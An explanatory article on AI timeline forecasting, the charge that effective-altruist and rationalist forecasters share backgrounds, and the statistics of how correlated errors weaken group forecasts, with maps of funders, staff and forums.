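# Shared worldviews and correlated errors among AI forecasters

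## Who forecasts AI, and what the charge of homogeneity claims

AI forecasters estimate, mostly in probabilities, when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability and what will follow. A person's or group's *AI timelines* are the probabilities they give to the dates at which some level of AI might arrive. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky gave "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to cause a qualitatively different future, a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that produced several long technical reports on AI timelines.

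Many people who publish numerical forecasts about AI belong to, or work close to, two overlapping communities, the effective altruists and the rationalists. Critics argue that agreement among these forecasters is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who share assumptions and have read the same things can make the same mistakes.

### The forecasters and their vocabulary

The AI Futures Project is a small research group that writes detailed scenarios and maintains a quantitative model of AI timelines. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI systems that take over programming in 2027, speed up their own improvement and far surpass the best humans within about a year. Epoch AI, a research institute, collects data on AI models and computing power, and combines many tests into one index of capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, matters here mainly for its data. It measures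 a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Other groups extrapolate the trend in time horizons.

Other forecasts come from larger groups. The Forecasting Research Institute runs tournaments and expert panels. The website Metaculus combines probabilities that members of the public enter on dated questions. In academic surveys, such as the one by the research group AI Impacts, large numbers of AI researchers give their expectations.

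A timeline is a spread of probability over many years, so a single date can mislead. In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast, recorded in 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave 2035 as his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning he thought it as likely as not to arrive by then. His group defines AGI as AI that beats the top human experts at basically all cognitive tasks. He said he might soon move his median to 2034, and he gave 2030 as the median for his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. Yet the single most likely year was about 2028 or 2029 for both men. Lifland's median is later because his distribution has a longer tail of late dates.

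*Effective altruism* (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and it is a large source of staff and money for work on AI risk. The *rationalist community* is the network around the discussion site LessWrong and related blogs, which promotes explicit probabilities and Bayesian reasoning. *Short-timeline forecasters* are people who expect human-level or transformative AI within roughly a decade, whatever their affiliation. Belonging to either of the first two groups does not imply a short timeline. In 2021, for example, Karnofsky ran one of EA's main funders but was not a short-timeline forecaster.

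Bayesian reasoning starts from a *prior*, the probability a person assigns to a claim before weighing new evidence. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two people see a striking new AI result and agree that it is three times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2035 as in a world where it does not. The first started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and moves to 3 to 9, or 25%. The second started at 50% and moves to 75%, so they still disagree widely even though they interpret the evidence the same way.

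A *superforecaster* on a panel is a generalist with a record of accuracy on short-range questions, often in geopolitics. The name comes from psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. A *domain expert* is chosen for their knowledge of the subject, here mostly AI, and may have no forecasting record.

### Four claims inside one charge

The complaint that AI forecasters are too alike combines four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

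1. Forecasters share backgrounds and sources. Records of employment, funding and reading can establish this.
2. Their errors are therefore correlated: when one forecaster misses, the others tend to miss the same way, so averaging does not cancel the errors. To show this, someone must compare many forecasts by the same people on resolved questions, meaning questions whose outcome is known.
3. The errors lean in one direction, which critics usually take to be fast progress and high risk. The test is whether the misses on resolved questions fall mostly on that side.
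4. Readers treat the forecasters' agreement as more evidence than it is. This concerns the inferences of journalists, officials and other forecasters, and a perfect record of the forecasts themselves would not settle it.

Forecasters can share a background without making the same errors. Two of the reports that Karnofsky drew on came from Open Philanthropy, yet their estimates differed widely. The "biological anchors" report, which estimates the cost of training an AI model as large as a human brain, implied about an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100. The "semi-informative priors" report relies on little more than the time, researchers and computing power already devoted to AI, and its central estimate for 2100 was 20%. Its author meant to show how much one could infer from so little information, so the two reports are not direct rivals. Lifland and Kokotajlo work together on the same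 model, but if AGI arrived in 2032, Kokotajlo's median would be two years early and Lifland's three years late. One question cannot establish that their errors are independent, since they might still err together across many questions, but it does show that people who work together need not err in the same direction.

Forecasters' errors can be correlated without favoring one direction overall. If twenty weather forecasters all rely on one computer model that runs too warm on some days and too cold on others, their errors can balance out over a year, and a check for directional error would find nothing. But on any given day all twenty are wrong together, and a twenty-first forecaster using the same model would add almost no information. AI forecasters who all extend the same test scores could likewise all be too hopeful about robots and too cautious about mathematics. This could happen even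 among people with no social ties to one another, if they used the same charts.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response to the 2027 scenario from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation long concerned with AI risk, notes that the scenario's dates are close to the views of at least one head of a leading AI company and to the aggregates on Metaculus and on Manifold, a prediction market. The Metaculus and Manifold graphs peaked around the end of 2027, with medians in 2031. The response also notes that the comparison is inexact, because the scenario's own graph concerned superhuman programmers and the other two concerned AGI. The number of independent sources here depends on whether the people on those platforms formed their views separately, which matching dates don't show, so a reader who counts three or four may be overcounting.

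Other readers give the forecasters' agreement almost no weight. Karnofsky describes a sceptic who finds the discussion small and insular and will not listen until a mature field of hundreds or thousands of experts has reached a consensus. Such a reader gives the agreement too little weight if any of the forecasters have looked carefully at separate evidence.

### The critics' case

An early version of the argument came from within effective altruism. In 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer, drawing on five years' experience of the movement, argued that a group which selects for shared values will develop blind spots. Effective altruists want to do the most good per dollar and per hour, and people who already agree on values and methods work together easily, so organisations prefer to hire and fund them. Cremer expected such people to think alike in other ways too, and to hold assumptions that nobody examines.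 She called an assumption "implicit" if the believer knows that alternatives exist but has never properly checked, and "mute" if the believer does not recognise it as an assumption and so cannot see an alternative.

She then describes a self-reinforcing cycle. Leaders choose staff and grantees who think as they do. People who disagree deeply leave or never join, and members' confidence in the group's intelligence makes it easy to dismiss outside criticism. Minor disagreements remain welcome, and in her view they reassure members that their feedback works even though they no longer hear deeper criticism.

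Cremer's firmest numbers concern ethics. In a 2019 survey, 81% of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the family of views that judge an act by its outcomes, compared with 23% of philosophers in a separate survey. She allowed that the effective altruists might be right, but said the difference might also come from selection or a common reading list. She conceded that there was little data on how alike members think and that much of her case rested on her own impressions.

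These figures support the claim of shared background. They have no direct bearing on AI timelines, since a consequentialist can expect AGI in 2030 or never. One of her complaints does concern forecasting. She wrote that members adjusted their probabilities for extreme events to account for extreme predictions because other members had made them. But it is sensible to give weight to experts, and members are often the closest thing to experts because few people outside the movement study such events. Whether they gave these predictions the right weight depends on how the experts reached their numbers.

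In AI as Normal Technology's 2024 *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists outside the movement, criticize forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They observe that the forecasting community overlaps strongly with effective altruism. They do not accuse individual forecasters of bias, but they suspect that people who already fear AI are more inclined to take up forecasting, and that little evidence exists that could change forecasters' minds afterwards, so the forecasts largely reflect their priors. They do not expect averaging the forecasts to help, because most forecasters might share the same biases.

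They also explain how such a lean could last. A few elections would expose a community of election forecasters that always favoured incumbents, but rare events give much weaker feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters on questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, if the two answer different sets of questions, it takes around a hundred million answers for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic score, and around a trillion under the Brier score, another standard way of marking probabilities against outcomes. The 1% floor affects only one question in a hundred and barely worsens the score even there, so luck on the other questions outweighs the difference.

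Those numbers are so large partly because of the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck on the other ninety-nine would cancel, and the same assumptions would bring the logarithmic figure down to roughly a hundred thousand. If every question had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. A tester with a long list of rare events could therefore identify people who overestimate their probability. But skill on that list might not carry over to forecasting human extinction. "AI as Normal Technology" stresses this doubt, arguing that extinction by AI is unlike anything on which anyone has a track record.

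One cause of high estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor identify is the way forecasts are scored, which is unrelated to community. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens, but it barely penalizes overestimates of rare events. They conclude that an unsure forecaster does best to report the higher end of their range. This incentive applies to forecasters of every affiliation, so even if someone demonstrated a lean towards high risk, that would not show that effective altruism had produced it.

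Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results or economic effects, because forecasters can build up a record on them. Directional error is easier to detect in these forecasts, since forecasters who expect too much progress will eventually be proved wrong, whereas overestimates of extinction risk may never be exposed. Even for milestones, the definition of the event can matter more than the probability. Metaculus once showed a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, based on forecasts from more than 1,300 people. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought a poor guide even to whether AI would replace workers.

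A related complaint is about too little outside checking. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer article about the neighbouring field of AI safety, reports that research there moves too fast for peer-reviewed journals to keep up. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study led by Shazeda Ahmed on why that field relies on practices such as forecasting, while most of science relies on peer review. But limited peer review is a weak reason to single out one community, since machine-learning researchers in general have also largely left journals for preprints.

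### The defenders' case

Defenders can accept that forecasters overlap in these ways without concluding that their agreement is groupthink. People who study the same good evidence should reach similar conclusions, and their agreement is then a sign that the evidence is strong. Climate scientists take similar degrees and use the same temperature records, yet few people treat their agreement on warming as groupthink. People may also join a community because of what they already believe. Someone who concludes from the evidence that AI may transform the world within a decade has good reason to join the people working on that problem. A critic who then maps the social ties may mistake a consequence of the forecast for its cause.

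AI researchers, the obvious outsiders to consult, are not neutral judges either. Karnofsky argues that they have thought little about timelines, and that relying on them alone would be like asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. They have some of the relevant knowledge, but building AI systems is a different activity from forecasting them.

In 2021 Karnofsky agreed that the discussion was "too small, homogeneous and insular", and acknowledged that AI forecasting, unlike climate science, had no field of experts behind it and nothing like the same consensus. But he argued against waiting for a consensus, which might arrive after the AI did. He added that publicizing an argument widely is a good way to find its flaws, and that if people ignored every claim without a consensus, true ideas could never gain one. Open Philanthropy had also paid for outside reviews of its main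 reports by machine-learning researchers, economists and neuroscientists, among others. Some reviewers disagreed on significant points, though in Karnofsky's judgement never in a way that showed a report contradicting a clear expert consensus. These reviews are a real check, and more than many research groups attempt, but they are weaker than the checks in climate science, where rival teams take their own measurements and build their own models, and where decades of outcomes have tested the predictions.

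The climate example shows that like-minded people can agree for good reasons. We could test whether AI forecasters do by having other people examine the same material. If evidence drives the agreement, informed outsiders should move towards the group's view as they study the material, and the group should forecast more accurately than outsiders on questions that resolve. If shared priors drive it, outsiders should mostly keep their original views. Partial movement is harder to interpret. Two people who start at 10% and 50% and weigh a result in exactly the same way can finish at 25% and 75%, which are further apart in percentage points even though both people took the evidence into account.

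## What correlated errors do to a group forecast

Averaging improves forecasts because individual errors partly cancel. When some forecasters name a date that is too early and others name one that is too late, the mean is often more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. Correlated errors cancel less, and even a modest correlation removes most of the advantage of a large group.

### How much an average gains from more people

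Suppose n forecasters each name a year for the same event. Assume for now that each person's errors average zero over many questions, that everyone's errors have the same variance s² (the average squared miss), and that any two people's errors have correlation r. When r = 0, knowing one person's miss doesn't help predict another's, and when r = 1, everyone misses by the same amount on any given question.

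The error of the group's mean is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Squaring that sum produces n terms in which an error multiplies itself, each worth s² on average, and n(n − 1) terms in which one person's error multiplies another's, each worth r·s² on average. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the mean = [n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

As the group grows, the term containing n shrinks but r·s² stays the same, so when r is positive the variance never falls below r·s².

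The *effective number of forecasters* is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as precise as the group's. The average of m independent forecasts has variance s²/m, and setting this equal to the expression above gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r). As n grows, m approaches 1/r.

The table assumes 20 forecasters, each with a typical error of 10 years. The standard error is the typical error of their mean forecast, which is the square root of that mean's variance.

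| Correlation r | Standard error, 20 forecasters | Effective number | Standard error, unlimited forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 years | 20 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4.9 years | 4.2 | 4.5 years |
| 0.5 | 7.2 years | 1.9 | 7.1 years |

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is r = 0.5, the mean of the 20 forecasts is about as accurate as the mean of 1.9 independent ones. Recruiting 980 more people would reduce its typical error by about two months. Someone who wrongly assumed independence would expect the mean to miss by about 2 years, but it typically misses by 7.

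Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the general problem, focusing on errors that follow a joint normal distribution. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, that the limit on precision tends to be "remarkably low", and that the value of each additional source can fall quickly. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* presents a model for pooling experts' whole distributions, and its results are also quite sensitive to dependence. Anyone who pools forecasts therefore has to assume some value of r, and ignoring r means assuming it is zero. Estimating r properly takes many resolved questions.

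The formula above treats all forecasters as equally good. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) examines how much one more expert adds when that expert's errors correlate with those of the existing panel. The extra expert can add nothing. Suppose Anna typically misses by 10 years, Ben by 20, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Under the normal model, Ben's error then equals Anna's error plus unrelated noise, so the best combination ignores his forecast. A plain average of the two would typically miss by 13 years, worse than Anna alone. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) likewise found that a simple average does not always beat an individual picked for skill, though they proved that some rule for combining the judgements, fixed in advance, always makes the crowd wise.

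### Shared error, directional error and agreement

So far the errors have averaged out to zero. A group with a directional error has a lean b that stays the same from question to question, such as a habit of expecting every milestone four years too soon. We can then split each person's miss into the fixed lean, a shared part that varies from question to question, like the error of weather forecasters who all rely on one model, and an individual part. Averaging over people reduces only the individual part:

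expected squared error of the mean = b² + r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/n.

In *Leveraging Diversity*, a set of slides on group performance, Scott Page gives the same result in terms of squared bias, variance and covariance. With a bias of four years, the 20 forecasters at r = 0.2 would typically miss by 6.3 years instead of 4.9.

A known, consistent bias is easy to correct, for example by adding four years to every forecast date. Shared errors that vary from question to question can't be corrected this way, because nobody knows their direction on the next question. A single question isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds of error. If AGI arrives ten years after everyone's forecast, the forecasters could have a consistent tendency to predict events too early, or the evidence could have misled them just this once.

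People who guess without conferring can still share a large error. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, asked students at the University of São Paulo to make independent guesses about three objects. The mean of 139 guesses at the length of a paper strip was only 1.8% too low, but the same students' mean guess for the number of pages in a book was 561, and the book had 784. In another group of 105, the mean guess for the number of candies in a jar was 531, and the jar held 636.

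Larger crowds did not help with the candies. When Nobre and Fontanari drew random subgroups from the 105 guesses, groups of five were the most likely to land within 5% of the truth, and their chance was only 14%. A single random guess was more likely to be that close than the mean of 20 or more. The means of small groups varied enough to sometimes land near the right answer, while those of large groups stayed close to the overall mean of 531. With the paper strip, where the shared error was tiny, accuracy rose steadily with group size.

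Forecasts can be correlated even when their errors are not. Good forecasters will give early dates for milestones that come early and late dates for those that come late, so their forecasts will move together because they all track the truth. Perfect forecasters would agree completely and have no errors to correlate. Forecasters can also disagree and still err in the same direction. If one says 2030 and another says 2040 for something that happens in 2060, their mean is 25 years too early. Averaging does little to reduce the error in this case because both dates are too early.

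On yes-or-no questions, forecasters' errors can correlate even when nobody has made a mistake, because every error is measured against the same outcome. Two people who give 50% to each toss of a fair coin are always wrong by the same amount in the same direction, so their errors correlate perfectly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older language models on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found a mean error correlation of 0.77, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Part of that correlation comes from flaws the models share, since all three overestimated the chance of "yes", and part comes from events that none of them could have foreseen. Spiro contrasts it with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, taken from earlier research, but the comparison is fair only if those people answered similarly unpredictable questions.

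### Page's identity and the price of diversity

Page is better known for another equation, which he calls the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd error = average individual error − diversity.

Here, crowd error is the squared error of the average forecast, average individual error is the mean of the individual forecasts' squared errors, and diversity is the mean squared distance of the forecasts from their average. Diversity in this sense depends only on how spread out the forecasts are, so colleagues in one office can be diverse, and a group from five continents has zero diversity if everyone forecasts 2035.

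Suppose three people forecast 2026, 2029 and 2032 for a milestone that arrives in 2030. They miss by 4, 1 and 2 years, so their average squared error is (16 + 1 + 4)/3 = 7. Their mean forecast is 2029, and the individual forecasts differ from it by 3, 0 and 3 years, so diversity is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. The crowd's squared error is 7 − 6 = 1, which matches the mean's one-year miss. For Francis Galton's contest to guess the weight of an ox, Page gives an average squared error of 2,956.0 and a diversity of 2,955.4. A typical guess was off by about 54 pounds, while the crowd was off by less than a pound.

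More diversity does not always make a crowd more accurate, even though the equation holds for any set of numbers. The political theorist Hélène Landemore wrote that a unit of diversity reduces collective error as much as a unit of average ability. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) explains that this is a mistake because both terms depend on the same forecasts, so changing one generally changes the other. If someone who says 2041 replaces the person who said 2032, diversity rises from 6 to 42, but average error rises from 7 to 46, so the crowd error rises from 1 to 4.

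A less accurate newcomer can also help. If the true date is 2030, three people who say 2026, 2027 and 2028 have a mean that is three years early. Replacing the third with someone who says 2037 moves the mean to 2030, although the newcomer misses by seven years and the person who left missed by two. The result depends on which way the newcomer errs compared with everyone else, which a panel's organiser cannot know in advance. When two groups have the same average individual error, the identity does guarantee that the more diverse group has the more accurate mean, as *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) notes. The same post proves that the identity holds for the distance measures called Bregman divergences and for no others. Squared distance is one of these, so the identity also covers probabilities under the Brier score.

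Nobre and Fontanari used their students' guesses to test whether more diverse groups are more accurate. Across 10,000 random subgroups at each of several sizes, the correlation between a group's diversity and its error in the candy experiment lay between −0.005 and 0.07. For the paper strip, it ranged from 0.28 in groups of ten to −0.11 in groups of sixty. Diversity was almost useless for predicting accuracy. But all these subgroups came from one pool of science and engineering students, so we can infer little from them about what happens when an organiser brings in people who use different evidence.

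### When everyone relies on the same evidence

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classic argument for large groups. It concerns majority votes on questions with two possible answers. If voters are right or wrong independently, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then larger groups do better and the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right only 51% of the time would produce a correct majority with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They consider this result absurd and attribute it to the premise of independence.

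Dietrich and Spiekermann's main example is a government that asks its economic advisers, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to each other. The advisers still read the same figures and interpret them with the same theories. If the figures make banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will make the same mistake. AI forecasters who separately extend the same published trend are in a similar position. Dietrich and Spiekermann's argument doesn't require any contact between forecasters, but contact can add to the problem through information cascades, in which people follow earlier public judgements and stop revealing their own evidence.

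They then show that adding people can make a group worse. Suppose half of all questions are easy, and each voter gets those right with probability 0.99. The other half are difficult, and each voter gets those right with probability 0.49. A single voter is right 74% of the time. A very large group is right only about half the time, because its majority is nearly always right on the easy questions and nearly always wrong on the difficult ones, where each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

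Their revised theorem replaces Condorcet's premises with two weaker ones. The first is that voters are independent once we hold fixed the particular problem, including all the evidence and other influences they share. The second is that voters are more often competent than not, meaning that a 60% chance of being right is at least as common across problems as a 40% chance, and likewise for every other pair of chances that add up to 100%. (The example above violates this, since 49% is common and 51% never occurs.) Under these premises larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones, but a group still "cannot beat the facts", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) puts it. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the shared evidence points the right way. If that share is 80%, the group's accuracy approaches 80%.

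The accuracy of a group's AI forecasts depends a lot on how often the evidence its members share is misleading. If extending a trend in test scores gives the right answer on nine questions out of ten, a large group that relies on it will do well, but its errors will come all at once when the trend breaks.

A group also shouldn't aim for the lowest possible correlation, because discussion can raise the correlation and still improve the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that deliberation makes people's sources more alike but gives each person more of them. In the variance formula, r rises and s may fall. Suppose our 20 forecasters start with a typical error of 10 years and r = 0.2, and sharing everything they know reduces their typical error to 6 years but raises r to 0.6. The effective number of forecasters drops from 4.2 to 1.6, yet the standard error of their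 mean improves slightly, from 4.9 years to 4.7. If the discussion had reduced the typical error only to 8 years, the standard error would have risen to 6.3 years. A close-knit community can therefore accept that its members' errors are highly correlated and still argue that its forecasts are good, but it needs evidence that its members have become accurate enough to compensate.

### When to push an average away from 50%

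Averages of probabilities are often too cautious, so forecasters sometimes *extremize* them by moving them closer to 0 or 1. This makes sense if the contributors know different things. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, describe a group in which everyone independently gives an event a 90% chance. If each person relies on different evidence, the combined evidence supports a figure somewhat above 90%, but the mean and the median both stay at 90%. They prove more generally that if forecasters are calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, any weighted average of their differing forecasts is underconfident.

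The right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example in which someone picks a coin at random from a basket that holds one fair coin and one with two heads. Two forecasters each see a flip come up heads and give the probability that the coin has two heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so the odds move from 1:1 to 2:1, and both say 2/3. The right joint answer depends on whether they saw the same flip, which can't be determined from the two forecasts alone. If they saw the same flip, the joint answer is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, the evidence counts twice, so the odds are 4:1 and the joint answer is 4/5.

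The number of distinct flips here corresponds to the effective number of forecasters. Twenty people who together saw four flips, all heads, should jointly say 94%, although each alone says 67%. If all twenty watched one flip, any extremizing is a mistake. The same is true of twenty AI forecasters who give a milestone a 70% chance because they have all read one chart. A common way to extremize is to square the odds, which would turn their 70% into 84% without any new evidence. If the chart is misleading, squaring the odds would make their shared error larger. In practice, sources usually overlap in part, and someone has to judge how much. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) analyses this case.

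Even the direction of the adjustment can be uncertain. Satopää and Ungar show that an average should move away from the base rate, which is 50% only in special cases. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have found signs of rain, so the average should go up. The usual rule of thumb would lower it, because zero is the nearer extreme. Anyone can look up the base rate for rain, but there is no such record for AGI by 2035. Someone with a prior of 10% would raise an average forecast of 30%, while someone with a prior of 50% would lower it.

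The proof also assumes that forecasters differ only because they have, or use, different information. If two people read the same result but end at 25% and 75% because they started from different priors, they share only one piece of evidence, and their disagreement is no reason to extremize.

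## Staff, funders, offices and forums: mapping the overlap

Forecasters who have worked in the same office, depended on the same foundation or read the same forum for years may have picked up the same information and priors. Public records show a good deal about these ties and can suggest where to look for correlation, but estimating the correlation r from the formulas above requires scored forecasts.

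### Ahmed's study of the AI safety community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from her time at Princeton published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in *First Monday* in 2024. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (roughly, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's choices) have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. A talk summary from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, lists the four activities they examined: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their view, the activities that recruit people and those that produce claims about AI reinforce each other, and members carry the ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

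Ahmed told the philosophy podcast *Overthink* (*Episode 101*) how the work began. In 2022 her team started by looking at the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, which collapsed later that year. They also looked at 80,000 Hours, a careers website with a large job board for effective altruists. Ahmed interviewed people in the field as well. Many of the people drawn to the field had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and a few had come from philosophy or physics. They had often read the same books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

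The study counts forecasting among the practices that sustain the community. Ahmed said on the podcast that the community has also set up its own polling organisations, whose figures on how many people expect AI to kill everyone then reach journalists and officials. Her team studied how the community forms and maintains itself, not how accurate its forecasts are, and a forecaster could belong to it and still have an excellent record.

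Because the study started from an EA careers site and the grantees of an EA-linked foundation, it was bound to find mostly people with EA ties. An economist who forecasts AI adoption for a bank would probably never have come up, so we can't use the study to estimate what share of AI forecasters belong to the community. The team also largely left out parallel groups, such as AI ethics researchers. Without that comparison, we don't know whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields.

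It is hard to tell who belongs to the effective altruism community. Ahmed found that some of her interviewees did not identify as effective altruists or believe in longtermism, and she had met people in EA-branded clothing who said they just liked the community. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview with several contributors to the same journal issue, she said that some computer science professors had used FTX money to buy a semester free of teaching and thought of it as a grant like any other. A map of funding would connect these professors to committed effective altruists, although the two groups might share few beliefs about the future of AI.

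The editors of that issue told Hendrix that its authors had reviewed one another's papers, which one editor called a "supportive peer review". Several of the papers had been hard to publish elsewhere, partly, the editors thought, because they criticised the computing community. The editors did ask the authors for their earlier reviews. Still, critics object to much the same practice in AI safety, where authors review one another within a sympathetic circle.

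### Founders and funders

The table lists eight groups that publish AI forecasts or the data behind them. Two of them appear here for the first time. Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions. Sage is a nonprofit that runs AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends and collects forecasts.

| Group | Founders or leading figures | Ties to other groups |
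|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | Eli Lifland, who works on its timelines model, also co-founded Sage and forecast with Samotsvety |
| Epoch AI | Jaime Sevilla and others | Staff advised the Forecasting Research Institute on a comparison of forecasts |
| METR | Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI | Began as a project of the Alignment Research Center |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Philip Tetlock | Received an Open Philanthropy grant for a panel of AI experts |
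| Metaculus | Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin, both physicists, and others | Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk |
| AI Impacts | Katja Grace and Paul Christiano | Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center |
| Sage (AI Digest) | Eli Lifland and others | Shares Lifland with AI Futures Project and Samotsvety |
| Samotsvety | Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland | Shares Lifland with AI Futures Project and Sage |

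If AI Futures Project, Sage and Samotsvety agree, the same person may have contributed to all three estimates. This overlap matters more in smaller groups. One member's forecast noticeably moves the average in a team of a dozen, but has almost no direct effect on a Metaculus question with more than a thousand forecasters.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the most prominent funder these groups share. It has made grants to Epoch AI, Metaculus, AI Impacts and Sage, and it funded the forecasts of AI test scores that Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned in 2021. It also recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose members forecast AI capabilities, adoption and economic effects. Open Philanthropy filed that grant under its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

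According to Transformer, the same funder spent more than $205 million on groups "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and the article's publication. The recipients include nonprofits, universities and individual researchers. A small group of EA-aligned donors also funds much of the training for new safety researchers, including the MATS and ARENA programmes. Federal agencies have shown limited interest in funding alignment research, so groups that want to do it have few other places to apply.

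A funder can influence a field without changing any forecasts, because it decides which groups survive and which questions get funded. A group that hopes for a second grant may also prefer questions that interest its funder. Someone worried about AI risk is more likely than a sceptic to pay for a panel on AI progress, but the panel's answers still depend on who its members are and what they believe.

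Funders have also paid for work that disagrees with or criticises them. The Transformer article warns that groupthink "may be mistaken for truth" in the network that Coefficient Giving helps to finance, and it discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Open Philanthropy's own reports also reached very different estimates. These cases show that the funder tolerates some dissent, but they don't show how many critical proposals it turned down or how many critics never applied.

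### Career paths, offices and forums

Paul Christiano has ties to several of these groups. After co-founding AI Impacts and working at OpenAI, he founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. By the time of Transformer's article, he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and his spouse was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR's staff include people from leading AI companies and from EA-linked funders and recruiters, including Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours.

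These ties extend to the AI companies as well as to effective altruism. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A former employee may know how quickly a company's models are really improving, but may also have absorbed its optimism. We can't tell from the staff list alone which effect is larger.

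Malcolm Murray came into the field from outside the network. In Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray*, he recalls learning about Tetlock's forecasting project from a David Brooks column in the *New York Times*. He joined in its third season, scored in the top 2% and became a superforecaster. He later led a chapter of the International AI Safety Report and became head of research at SaferAI, which works on AI risk. He had built a forecasting record on general world events before taking his current posts, which, viewed alone, would place him near the centre of the AI safety community.

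Many people in the field live near one another. Transformer names London and the San Francisco Bay Area as the field's main centres, and notes that Berkeley and San Francisco are 13 miles apart. METR, AI Impacts and AI Futures Project have all worked from Berkeley. In effective altruist and rationalist circles, colleagues sometimes share houses or date one another, so someone who disputes a colleague's timelines may be disagreeing with a housemate or partner.

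Hiring can keep such a network closed without anyone intending it. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his own team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows, because a stranger needs vetting. Hiring acquaintances saves a team time, but if every team does it, people without connections rarely get in.

Many of the same people also meet online, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. *From paperclips to bombs*, a study of how LessWrong discusses AI risk, reports that 56.5% of the site's members work in computing and 63.9% favour consequentialist ethics. Moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears, and users vote posts and comments up or down. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, admits people who have earned existing members' trust, and working on alignment professionally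 is not enough. These filters keep out weak posts but could also keep out good arguments from people who don't write the way members do, although Transformer credits both sites with detailed, good-faith discussion that formal venues rarely match.

The Forecasting Research Institute has posted its results on the Effective Altruism Forum, and *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), also posted there, summarises 11 Metaculus analyses. Regular readers see much the same evidence and objections, whether or not they call themselves effective altruists. Posting on the forum doesn't make an organisation part of effective altruism, since many people read about forecasts there.

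### Close ties and different forecasts

Shared background need not produce shared errors, and some closely linked groups have published very different numbers.

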